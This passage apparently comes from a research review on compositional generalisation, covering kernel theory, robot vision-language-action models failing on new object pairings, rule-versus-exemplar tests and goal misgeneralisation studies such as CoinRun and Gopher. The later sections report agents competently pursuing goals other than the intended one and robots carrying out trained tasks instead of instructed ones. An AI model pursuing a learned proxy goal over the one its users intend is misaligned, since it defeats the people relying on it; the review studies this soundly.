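Their theory is about kernel models, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. These are simpler than most neural networks but approximate some of them well, for example very wide ones. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. By this measure, a red circle is exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. For an input with two parts, z₁ and z₂, the model's output then takes the form

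f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to each combination, and it lets the model memorise any training set, however irregular. For a combination that was not in training, this term drops out, so the model can only add up a value for each part.

An additive model can handle a task like adding two numbers that it has to infer from symbols, but not working out which things belong to the same category. If a model learns that A and B belong together, and that B and C do, it should infer that A and C do too. No additive model can get this right in general, because whether two things match is not the sum of a score for each.

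Lippl and Stachenfeld also show that a kernel model can fail on tasks that addition could solve. The model may partly memorise the training combinations alongside the rule, or rely on a feature that just happened to accompany the right answer. They found the same behaviour in several kinds of deep network. But those networks also learned additive tasks, so the match is weaker evidence of what deep networks can do on other tasks.

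Another approach is to build a network from modules that each handle one part of the problem. In their review of this work, Lippl and Stachenfeld note that Simon Schug and others have obtained guarantees of compositional generalisation by restricting how the modules combine, for example to adding up their outputs. This restriction also limits what the network can learn, but without it, training often fails to divide the work among the modules as intended. IMAGINE avoids this problem because its design fixes the division, with one network that processes each object separately.

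### When members of a category behave differently

Growing things in Playground is a case where addition breaks down. Write 1 if bringing a supply makes the target grow and 0 if it does not:

| | animal | plant |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1 | 0 |
| water | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a learner gives each supply a score a and each target a score b, and predicts growth from their sum. Its experience with animals tells it that

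a(food) + b(animal) = 1 and a(water) + b(animal) = 1

so a(food) = a(water). Whatever score it gives to plants, food and water will come out equal. An additive learner that has practised only on animals should therefore choose between the two at random when it first faces a plant, and IMAGINE's agents did bring them about equally often. This does not prove that the agents add up scores, because any learner with no reason to prefer one supply would behave in the same way.

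Seeing a plant grow with water would not correct this error, because an additive learner would then predict 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for plants given food as well. No additive scores fit all four cells exactly, since the two diagonals would need equal sums, but one sums to 2 and the other to 1. The learner could classify all four cells correctly by using a cut-off, for example by scoring food 1, water 2, animals 1 and plants 0, and predicting growth whenever the total is at least 2. But feeding and watering animals would give it no reason to score water above food.

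According to the same theory, a learner can carry an exception from one member of a category to the rest if the input has a third part that marks the category. Suppose each example names a category, an object type and a supply, and the learner has tried both food and water on roses. It now has a value for the pair "plant, food" and another for "plant, water". Food with a cactus is a new combination, but the pair "plant, food" is familiar, so the learner can correctly predict that food will fail. Playground does not provide this marker, so IMAGINE has to build it from the caregiver's words. Kernel models of the kind Lippl and Stachenfeld studied could not do so, because their representations do not change with training.

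Most of the successes and guarantees above rely on the parts behaving the same way in every combination. Keysers and colleagues required this of their dataset by excluding rules that contain an "if". In Playground, however, "grow" amounts to "bring food or water if it is an animal, and water if it is a plant". The measure used by Keysers and colleagues would count "grasp lion" and "grow tree" in the toy example as equally new, although only "grow tree" calls for different behaviour. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that lifting works almost identically for every object in their room. Uselis and colleagues asked their networks to recognise objects, not to act on them, and changing a square's colour does not change its shape.

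To handle members that differ, a learner needs further information about how they differ. This could be a built-in assumption. Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that data on familiar arrangements do not determine what happens in new ones, but they also showed that some predictions become possible if the learner knows which properties of which objects affect one another. Alternatively, the agent can try things out and receive feedback on how it is doing.

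### What feedback adds

In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) tested how much feedback helps agents with new combinations. They built BabyAI-XGen, a version of the BabyAI grid world that lets researchers control which combinations appear in training. Their agents learned to fetch and place objects by imitating recorded attempts, then faced new pairings of colour and shape.

Agents that learned from about 12,000 near-perfect demonstrations per task succeeded in only 16.9% of the new cases. Agents that learned from a mixture in which two thirds of the demonstrations contained random mistakes, later corrected by the demonstrator, did no better (15.1%). But when each demonstration in the mixture came with comments on what was going right or wrong, such as a note that the demonstrator had picked up the wrong object, success rose to 68.0%. Numerical rewards given at the same moments worked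 just as well (69.6%), so the benefit did not depend on language.

Feedback also made additional data more useful. With all of the data instead of a quarter of it, the agents with perfect demonstrations improved from 13% to 17%, and the agents with comments from 51% to 68%.

Some of the success on new pairings in these figures may come from correction during the test, because the feedback appears to have continued. An agent that hears it has picked up the wrong object can put it down and try another. McCallum and colleagues tested agents without feedback as a separate condition, using only familiar combinations. When the comments were removed or replaced with random sentences, the performance of agents that had learned from comments alone collapsed. Agents that had learned from both comments and rewards, and had also practised predicting the comments, kept 70% to 80% of their performance.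 IMAGINE's agents get no such feedback during an attempt.

The agents in this study learned by imitating demonstrations. An agent that the researchers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same amount of data did hardly better than chance on the new pairings. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more experience than imitation, so this result is weak evidence of how that agent would do with more data.

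*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* looks at reward from a different angle, with language models that answer in text. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to reproduce the correct answer token by token. In the alternative method, the model writes eight answers to the same question, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

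A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The gains were modest. Llama's average on the hard CFQ splits rose from 81.1% to 83.1%, and its score on SCAN's longer commands rose from 11.9% to 18.5%. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for correct parts and structure, raised the SCAN score further, to 23.4%, but across all the tests it did about as well as the simple reward. Wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning contained more of the short sequences common in the training data than those after training with a reward, as if the model were repeating familiar phrases.

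Most of the gain disappeared when the models had ten tries at each question. On the hardest CFQ split, at least one of the ten answers was correct for 83.3% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning and for 83.4% after training with the simple reward. The reward had mainly taught the model to put a correct answer first when it could already produce one. Training with the reward also worked only after a round of ordinary fine-tuning, because a model starting from scratch hardly ever produced a correct answer.

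Rewarding outcomes therefore helps with a new combination only if the learner already gets it right sometimes. IMAGINE's agents could learn to water plants because they brought water about half the time before any practice. If their experience with animals had taught them to carry only food, they might never have found out that water works.

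## Why do robots that know every part of an instruction still fail on new pairings?

Most robots that follow written instructions learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. They do not get the kind of practice that taught IMAGINE's agents to water plants, so nothing in their training corrects an old movement that does not suit a new task.

The usual design is the vision-language-action model, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, write as

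a_t ~ π_θ(· | X_t)

Here X_t is the input at time t (pieces of the camera images followed by pieces of the instruction), a_t is the action, and π_θ is the policy with its learned weights θ. In models such as π0 and GR00T, a network pretrained on images and text processes the input, and a second network, the action expert, turns the result into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of these, takes new images and predicts the next sequence.

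Researchers usually adapt such a model to their own robot with a few dozen demonstrations per task, and it then often completes over 95% of those tasks. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes new combinations as the hardest task for these models.

### Three places for each object

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, built a test in which only the pairing of object and place is new. A simulated arm stands at a table with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and must grasp the one named in its instruction. The objects stand in five regions, each 4 by 6 cm. In training, each object appears in three of the regions, and in the test it appears in the other two. Before the test, the robot has therefore grasped every object and reached into every region.

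The researchers used SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, and scored 100 attempts per condition in three ways:

- Success: the robot is holding the named object at the end.
- Grasp-anything: the robot has held at least one object at some point, whether or not it was the right one.
- Reach: the hand ends within 5 cm of the named object.

| Training and test | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
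|---|---|---|---|
| One region per object, same region in the test | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Three regions per object, same regions in the test | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Three regions per object, other two in the test | 0% | 31% | 2% |

On new pairings, the robot's hand ended up somewhere other than the right object in 98 of 100 attempts, but the robot still picked something up in 31. On familiar pairings, the hand always ended up at the right object, and the failures came from poor grasping. The success rate alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

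The reach score of 2% is also well below chance, since a robot that went to one of the five objects at random would reach the right one about 20% of the time. Most likely, the robot responded to the name "mug" by moving its hand to places where mugs had stood in training. It must also have used its cameras, because each object had three possible places in training and the hand always reached the right one. It seems to have used the image to choose among the places it had learned for a mug, without being able to find one anywhere else. However, the scores do not record where the hand went, so some attempts may have ended over bare table.

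The robot also lost some skill when each object had three places instead of one. Success on familiar pairings fell from 90% to 44%, even though the hand still reached the object every time. The further drop in grasp-anything, from 57% to 31%, is harder to interpret because the robot may have grasped less well or tried to pick up an apple with a movement meant for a marker.

In another experiment, Emukpere and colleagues put the objects anywhere on the table. SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of attempts after 10,000 demonstrations and in 1% after 100,000. With a single object on the table, success rose to 15%. The researchers take this as evidence that the main difficulty is choosing the right object. I find this only partly convincing, because the robot still failed 85% of the time when there was only one object. The test with small regions gives clearer evidence of a problem with pairings.

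A similar test shows that larger models have the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tabletop tasks in which objects stay close to fixed positions. In one set of ten tasks, the objects trade places, so the butter is where the chocolate pudding was. π0 and its successor π0.5 have published success rates of 98.8% and 98.2% on the original tasks, but they scored 0.3% and 2.3% after the swap.

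### How an old movement takes over

Imitation learning trains a network to predict the recorded movement, and the network can use any cue that helps it do so. If the butter is always on the left in training, "move left" works as well as "find the butter". If a scene always comes with the same task, the network can predict the movement from the scene and ignore the instruction. A new pairing separates cues that used to occur together, and the robot follows whichever one it learned to rely on.

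Some models rely on the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several models still did well on LIBERO when the researchers removed the instruction. The researchers also compared scenes with and without the objects from trained tasks, and concluded that these objects make the robot revert to its trained behaviour. Yang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction in a scene where it had learned ten tasks. The model turned on the stove in one attempt and put a bowl on a plate in another.

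*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also describes cases in which the instruction triggers a familiar trajectory, whatever the current image shows. *AC-VLA* (2026) describes a related problem, "trajectory overfitting", in which the model memorises picking up an object and putting it down as one continuous movement. If every demonstration with object A ends at the same target, the model does not learn "grasp A" as a separate movement that it can combine with a different ending.

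A robot can go to the wrong place even if its network has located the right one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reviews an experiment in which researchers took π0.5's internal representation of the image from a run with one instruction and inserted it into a run with another. This could redirect the arm to the first instruction's target, so the representation must have contained that target's location. Training a model to recognise objects better may not help if the part that controls the arm does not use that information.

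### Habits and missing skills

The clearest evidence that robots fall back on trained tasks comes from attempts in which they competently complete the wrong task. On Yang and colleagues' five new pairings of object and target in LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 50.9% of attempts, far more often than π0 or GR00T. In another 38.4%, nearly four fifths of its failures, it completed a trained task with the same object. For example, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack, as it had in training. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

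A variant called π0-FAST had more mixed results. It succeeded in 19.5% of attempts, completed a trained task with the same object in 41.9%, and completed no task in 33.7%. When it completed no task, it may have grasped poorly, or its hand may have gone to a location from training where there was nothing to pick up. A reach score like the one Emukpere and colleagues used would help separate these cases.

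π0-FAST's successes were also very uneven. It put the cream cheese on the plate in 88.0% of attempts but on the stove in only 1.3%. Each part of the failed instruction was familiar, since the model put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on the stove almost every time. As with the network that could "run around right" but not "walk around right", success on one new pairing is poor evidence of a rule.

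### Borrowing a movement from another task

Yang and colleagues also developed a remedy called CRAFT, which they tested with four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. In the demonstrations, each cube goes onto the plate of its own colour. The test uses the twelve mismatched pairings, such as the blue cube on the green plate.

As in the SCAN test with "jump", the training data supports a narrower rule. In this case, the rule is that cubes belong on plates of their own colour. Each cube also starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so putting it on the nearest plate would often work too.

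CRAFT removes this ambiguity by changing the instructions during training. For example, it takes an image of the robot reaching for the blue cube and pairs it with an instruction to pick up the green cube and put it on the red plate. No demonstration shows the correct movement for this image and instruction, but another demonstration shows the robot picking up the green cube.

To use that demonstration, the model forms two internal representations. The skill representation comes from the image and the instruction, and should capture what the robot has to do now. The state representation comes from the image alone. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the state representation from the real recording of the green cube, and trains the model to predict the recorded movement. The model can predict this movement correctly only if the skill representation encodes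 "pick up the green cube". In other altered examples, only a later step changes, such as which plate the cube should go on, and the model learns to continue its current movement.

The full training objective is

L_total = L_fm + β L_skill + γ L_cf

- L_fm is the ordinary error in imitating the demonstrations.
- L_skill is low when representations of the same skill are interchangeable between recordings and those of different skills are not.
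- L_cf is the error on the altered instructions.
- β and γ set the weight of the last two terms, and the researchers used 0.03 and 1.

Both kinds of altered example were necessary. With π0.5, success on new pairings was 14.7% when the examples changed only the current step, 0.4% when they changed only later steps, and 84.2% when training used both kinds. The next table compares CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. In the harder task, the robot also has to press a coloured button.

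| Model | Cube and plate: ordinary | Cube and plate: CRAFT | With button: ordinary | With button: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

With CRAFT, success on familiar pairings stayed at 94% or higher. On a real robot running π0.5, successes on new pairings rose from 9 out of 60 with ordinary fine-tuning to 43 out of 60 with CRAFT, and both versions completed 19 of 20 familiar ones. The robot with ordinary fine-tuning had the skills it needed, but it could pick up the blue cube as instructed and then put it on the blue plate, as in the familiar pairing, instead of the green one.

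These large gains suggest that the demonstrations already contained most of what the robots needed. But the altered instructions come from the same twelve pairings as the test, so the robot has practised with the test instructions even though it has never seen a complete demonstration of them. This resembles IMAGINE's practice on invented goals, except that CRAFT's feedback comes from borrowed recordings rather than a learned reward function. Leaving some pairings out of the altered instructions as well would be informative. Yang and colleagues also used the same test attempts to choose the best stage of training and to report its score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for every method they compared.

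CRAFT needs a demonstration of every step and a fixed order of steps. Even with both, some combinations remain harder than others. On the task with a button, most of GR00T's successes came from two of the six new combinations: the red cube with the blue plate and button, and the blue cube with the red plate and button. In both, the plate and button have the same colour, as they do in training, so only their pairing with the cube is new.

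### Predicting what should happen

Mishra and colleagues tried to get new combinations from a video-prediction model. Such models learn from huge amounts of footage, so they may be able to depict cream cheese landing on a cabinet even if no robot demonstration shows it. Their model predicts the next 1.7 seconds of the scene, and an action network turns the video model's internal features into movements.

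Sometimes the video model predicted the correct outcome for a new task and the action network carried out an old trajectory anyway. The opposite also happened on familiar tasks, where the prediction was wrong but the robot succeeded by doing what it had learned. To measure how much the action network uses the prediction, Mishra and colleagues defined the temporal ratio:

TR = attention to predicted future frames / attention to the current frame

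Attention here means the weight the action network gives to each part of its input. The ratio was higher in successful attempts. It rose when the robot had to select an object or a destination, and fell during precise grasping and placing.

The remedy strengthens the influence of the instruction and the prediction when this ratio rises. The action network starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in ten steps. Guidance changes the correction v that it makes at each step:

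v_guided = v + s (0.1 Δ_lang + 0.3 Δ_plan)

Δ_lang is the change that the instruction makes to the correction, and Δ_plan is the change that a longer video prediction makes. The factor s is TR/TR₀ − 1, kept between 0 and 2, where TR₀ is the ratio at the start of the attempt. If the ratio starts at 2 and rises to 3, s = 0.5 and guidance acts at half its basic strength. If it falls below 2, s = 0 and guidance switches off, so that it does not disturb the grasp. Guidance at constant strength cut success on familiar tasks from 94.3% to 84.3%, while the adaptive version kept it at 94.0%.

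Mishra and colleagues tested new combinations on three sets of LIBERO tasks: the swapped objects, familiar objects with new destinations, and one that combines new spatial arrangements with new objects to pick up. π0's success rate averaged 1.7% and π0.5's averaged 26.8%. The video-based system reached 55.7% without guidance and 59.4% with it.

Guidance therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement, and the fine-tuning method mattered more. The 55.7% came from LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, while retraining the entire video model gave 33.0% under the same conditions. The researchers suggest that full retraining destroys knowledge from pretraining that helps with new combinations. Yang and colleagues' results support this for one model, π0.5, which scored 46.3% on mismatched cubes and plates with LoRA and 8.4% with full fine-tuning. But π0 and GR00T stayed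 below 3% even with LoRA.

On the swapped objects, the video-based system scored 40.0% with or without guidance, compared with 2.3% for π0.5. Guidance can make performance worse when the predicted video is wrong, because the robot then follows the wrong prediction more closely. The 55.7% score was the best result from a search over many settings on these same tasks, so it probably overstates how well the system would do on a new set of tasks.

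A real robot with two arms gave similar results. Its training scenes had only one container, while the test scenes had two and the instruction specified which to use. π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts, the video-based system in 43, and the guided version in 50. Some of the test pairings were familiar, and Mishra and colleagues expected a robot that could handle objects well but not generalise to succeed about 50% of the time. The difference between 43 and 50 could be due to chance.

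Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, likewise found that robots often fail to locate the right target but can still handle objects once they are near the target. Their method, ReGuide, corrects where the robot goes and keeps its existing handling skills. They report gains of up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. Gains that large would be hard to explain if the robots had lost their handling skills.

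### Do the reports of success rule out the same shortcuts?

Some developers are much more optimistic. *π0.7* (2026) claims that a newer model from the company Physical Intelligence can recombine skills to do new tasks without further training. The developers acknowledge that it is hard to tell what is truly new to a model trained on so much data. But they argue that "remixing" old skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that users benefit whether or not a behaviour is strictly new.

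A demonstration of a robot carrying out an unusual instruction is weak evidence that it can recombine skills, because the training data may contain that pairing or a similar one. It also doesn't show how often the robot would fail. A held-out test addresses both problems by keeping specific pairings out of training and counting every attempt. Mishra and colleagues, who cite π0.7 among larger recent systems, conclude that such systems reduce the gap between familiar and new combinations but do not remove it.

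In *Riemann-1.0*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) report that their model, trained on over 200,000 hours of human and robot activity, achieved success rates of 99.0% on LIBERO, 62.6% on RoboCasa-365 and 85.0% on long tasks with real robots. The LIBERO score is almost no evidence of how the model handles new pairings, because the standard version tests trained tasks with objects close to their usual places. Cosmos-Policy, another model that predicts video, scored 98.5% on the standard tasks but 10.5% on Mishra and colleagues' recombined ones.

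RoboCasa-365 may be more informative, since Sun and colleagues describe it as compositional. But a task can be compositional because it has many steps and still contain no new pairing, if the training data includes the same steps in the same combination. The same applies to the long tasks with real robots. A high score on these tasks shows that the robot can complete a long sequence without a fatal mistake, which is difficult in itself. Swapping the positions of the butter and the chocolate pudding would test more directly whether Riemann-1.0 still relies on the old shortcut.

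## Did the agent learn the intended rule, another rule, or only a resemblance?

An agent can also handle a new combination correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent has watered several green bushes, seen them grow, and now carries water to a green cactus. It may have learned to water living things, as its designers intended. It may instead have learned to water green things, a rule that also fits everything it has seen. Or it may have no rule and treat the cactus like a bush it remembers because the two look alike.

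A red cactus and a green lamp are more useful tests than a green cactus, which all three explanations predict the agent will water. An agent with the intended rule waters the red cactus and ignores the lamp, while an agent that goes by green does the reverse. Both objects partly resemble the bushes, so the choice of an agent that goes by resemblance depends on how much colour counts in the comparison.

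Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, warn that a successful judgement about a new case does not show which mechanism produced it. A person may have formed general knowledge while learning, or may combine separate memories only when the question comes up. The researchers set out to decide between these two accounts but came to agree that both are probably right.

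Some evidence suggests that people use rules. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Casale and others, in which people learned to sort lines by length and slope and then saw lines outside the range they had trained on. They sorted the new lines correctly only when the rule was easy to put into words. Not all psychologists accept that this shows a separate mechanism for rules.

### A protocol with three training sets

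*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test for any system that sorts things into categories. A rule-based learner decides by the few features that define the category, and an exemplar-based learner decides by overall similarity to the examples it remembers. The test uses two features, a discriminant that determines the right answer and a distractor that does not.

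In the watering example, the discriminant is whether an object is a bush or a lamp, and the distractor is its colour. The researchers train separate copies of the learner on three different sets of examples and test them all on the same unseen combination, a red bush.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner on the red bush | Exemplar-based learner on the red bush |
|---|---|---|---|
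| Cue conflict | 50% green bushes (water), 50% red lamps (don't) | depends on which feature it chose | undecided |
| Zero-shot | 50% green bushes (water), 50% green lamps (don't) | waters it | waters it |
| Partial exposure | 50% green bushes (water), 25% green lamps and 25% red lamps (don't) | waters it | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, kind and colour predict the answer equally well. If the learner waters the red bush, it is using kind, and if it doesn't, it is using colour. The choice shows which feature the learner picks up more easily, but not whether it uses rules.

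"Zero-shot" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the learner has never seen a red object. Rule-based and exemplar-based learners should both succeed. The rule-based learner can use only the object's kind, since colour never varied. For the exemplar-based learner, a red bush shares its kind with a green bush but shares neither kind nor colour with a green lamp.

Partial exposure adds red lamps, and the two learners now differ. The rule-based learner has seen that lamps of either colour need no water, so it concludes that colour makes no difference. The exemplar-based learner finds that the red bush matches the green bush in kind and the red lamp in colour. The green lamp, which the rule-based learner relied on for its conclusion, has no influence here because it shares neither kind nor colour with the red bush.

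Two formulas summarise the results:

FLB = A_CC − 0.5

EvR = A_ZS − A_PE

- A_CC, A_ZS and A_PE are the average accuracies on the unseen combination after cue-conflict, zero-shot and partial-exposure training.
- FLB is the feature-level bias. It runs from −0.5 (the learner always follows the distractor) to 0.5 (it always follows the discriminant).
- EvR is the exemplar-versus-rule propensity. It is near 0 for a rule-based learner and higher for an exemplar-based one.

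For example, suppose some agents score 0.95 after zero-shot training and 0.60 after partial exposure. Their EvR is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the red lamps lowered their score by 35 percentage points, although the lamps gave them no reason to treat red bushes differently. If the same agents score 0.30 after cue-conflict training, their FLB is −0.20, which means they find colour easier to learn than kind.

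A low EvR is evidence of a rule only if the zero-shot score is high. Agents that score 0.55 and 0.54 have an EvR of 0.01, but they have barely learned the task. An average score of 0.60 can also hide differences between agents. It might come from agents that each water the red bush about 60% of the time, or from a group in which 60% always water it and the rest never do.

### What kind of learner is a neural network?

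Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on learners whose behaviour they already understood. The learners classified points on a plane, where only one of the two coordinates mattered. Neither coordinate was easier to learn, so feature-level bias could not confuse the results.

A linear model, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. Adding the product of the two coordinates as a feature made its EvR clearly positive. A penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero (L1) brought it back to zero, and a milder penalty (L2) only reduced it. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, had a high EvR, especially when only very close points counted as similar. EvR therefore seems to measure what it is supposed to.

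Neural networks fell between the two, and wider networks behaved more like exemplar-based learners than a very small one did.

In the text test, an LSTM, the type of network that also reads IMAGINE's phrases, had to decide whether IMDb film reviews were positive. The distractor was whether the review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Accuracy on the unseen combination was 84% after zero-shot training, 19.7% after cue conflict and 30.1% after partial exposure, which gives an EvR of 0.54 and an FLB of −0.3.

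This EvR probably overstates how much the network relies on exemplars. A learner that favoured neither cue should score about 50% after partial exposure, but this one scored 30.1%, so it was following the word "film". Part of the gap must come from "film" being much easier to learn than sentiment.

The image test shows more clearly how separate the two biases are. Dasgupta and colleagues trained residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, on celebrity photographs, using six pairs of features such as an open mouth and lipstick. EvR was higher for pairs with a stronger feature-level bias, but it was still positive when they controlled for that bias. Network size made no difference.

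Blond men are rare in this dataset. Networks trained to tell men from women classified blond men correctly 60% of the time when their training data included blond women but no blond men. Accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers removed the blond women as well. The networks had taken blond hair as a sign of being a woman, so the additional data made them worse at classifying blond men.

Partial exposure creates a correlation between the two features (ρ = 0.58), and the networks may simply have learned that correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues responded to this objection by training on other datasets with the same correlation, and the networks did much better. But those datasets included examples of the test combination, which made up 1% to 25% of the relevant class. The result shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine how the networks generalise, but the improvement is less surprising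 because the networks had already seen the combination.

Most tests of new combinations also involve partial exposure. IMAGINE's agents passed such a test with the red tree, but they had seen many other combinations of colour and object, which could help even an exemplar-based learner. To measure their EvR, researchers would need to train a second group that never sees anything red and compare the two groups on the red tree.

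### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent is trying to achieve. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

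These agents competently pursued the wrong goal, an example of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout, since the agents received it only for reaching the coin. But in training, going to the right earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. When they made the coin invisible to agents trained with a fixed coin, those agents scored almost the same as before, so the agents had been collecting misplaced coins only by bumping into them.

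"Go to the right" is only one of several descriptions that fit the agents' behaviour. They might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and went through to the other side every time.

The agents also contained a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not noticeably change when a coin was present. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so the two networks had learned different things and neither had learned the intended goal. IMAGINE's policy and reward function can differ in a similar way when the agent brings food to a plant.

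Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability. They compare how probable the agent's path τ is under two hypotheses:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed table of reactions to what is directly in front of it, and η is the prior probability of each goal or device. If the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

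The researchers tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the agent was goal-directed when the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. These results are reassuring, but the calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

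### Could the agent have done the right thing?

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal, since otherwise its failure would reflect a lack of ability. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training examples, makes it do the task well. The tuning must be quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

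They call this definition provisional. It doesn't specify how much tuning is too much, and extra training may teach an ability instead of revealing one. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% of the levels is suggestive but doesn't meet the definition, because those agents trained with some misplaced coins from the start.

A model's capability is easiest to show when the model uses it in the same attempt as the error. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples of asking the user for the two unknown numbers in a sum and then working it out. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before correctly answering 8. Gopher could do the sum, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

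Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is less clear. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. The researchers list the agent's abilities as moving through the environment and imitating others. But to achieve the intended goal with the new partner, it would also have to work out the order without help. If it can't do that, the example doesn't meet their definition.

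Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, notes that a wrong goal can also look like a lack of ability. For example, researchers found that a system for detecting skin cancer was more likely to classify a photograph as malignant if it contained a ruler. A hospital would see only that such a system was bad at finding tumours, even though it may be very good at finding rulers. Hadshar adds that behaviour alone cannot establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has one at all. Shah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining goals in terms of behaviour, without claiming that the model represents a goal internally.

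On this definition, an agent that carries water to a lamp when told to grow it is not showing goal misgeneralisation, because no agent can grow a lamp. The behaviour can still be a meaningful overgeneralisation. Bringing food to a cactus is harder to classify. The agent may have the right goal but be wrong about how to achieve it, or its goal may be just to bring the cactus a supply. Both would produce the same behaviour until the agent learns from the result.

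### A thousand agents and two objects

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. It seemed to have learned the colour of its goal and ignored the shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with this test. The agent saw the maze at such a low resolution that the line disappeared completely about half the time, while the gem did so only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

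The researchers built a smaller maze in which both objects were always large enough to be visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. A competent agent reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so the researchers could distinguish preference from ability. Agents heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of attempts as a full preference.

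Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when the line was green, many preferred it to the gem. Some agents seemed to choose by colour and others by shape, or the same agent seemed to switch between the two.

The explanation probably lies in how the agents see colour. An image reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects appear like this:

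| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. If it used the green channel, it would miss a red line and go for the yellow gem, so it would appear to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent would detect both and could choose the line, which would look like a preference for shape. The choice of channel seems to have been arbitrary, since agents that had to choose between a red and a green line on a black background split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

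The agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The channels therefore explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had perhaps learned something about shape. In another experiment, agents trained to find a red line on black had only one channel to use, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not expect this result and say they cannot explain it.

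Of 512 agents that had learned to find a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably never see such a case.

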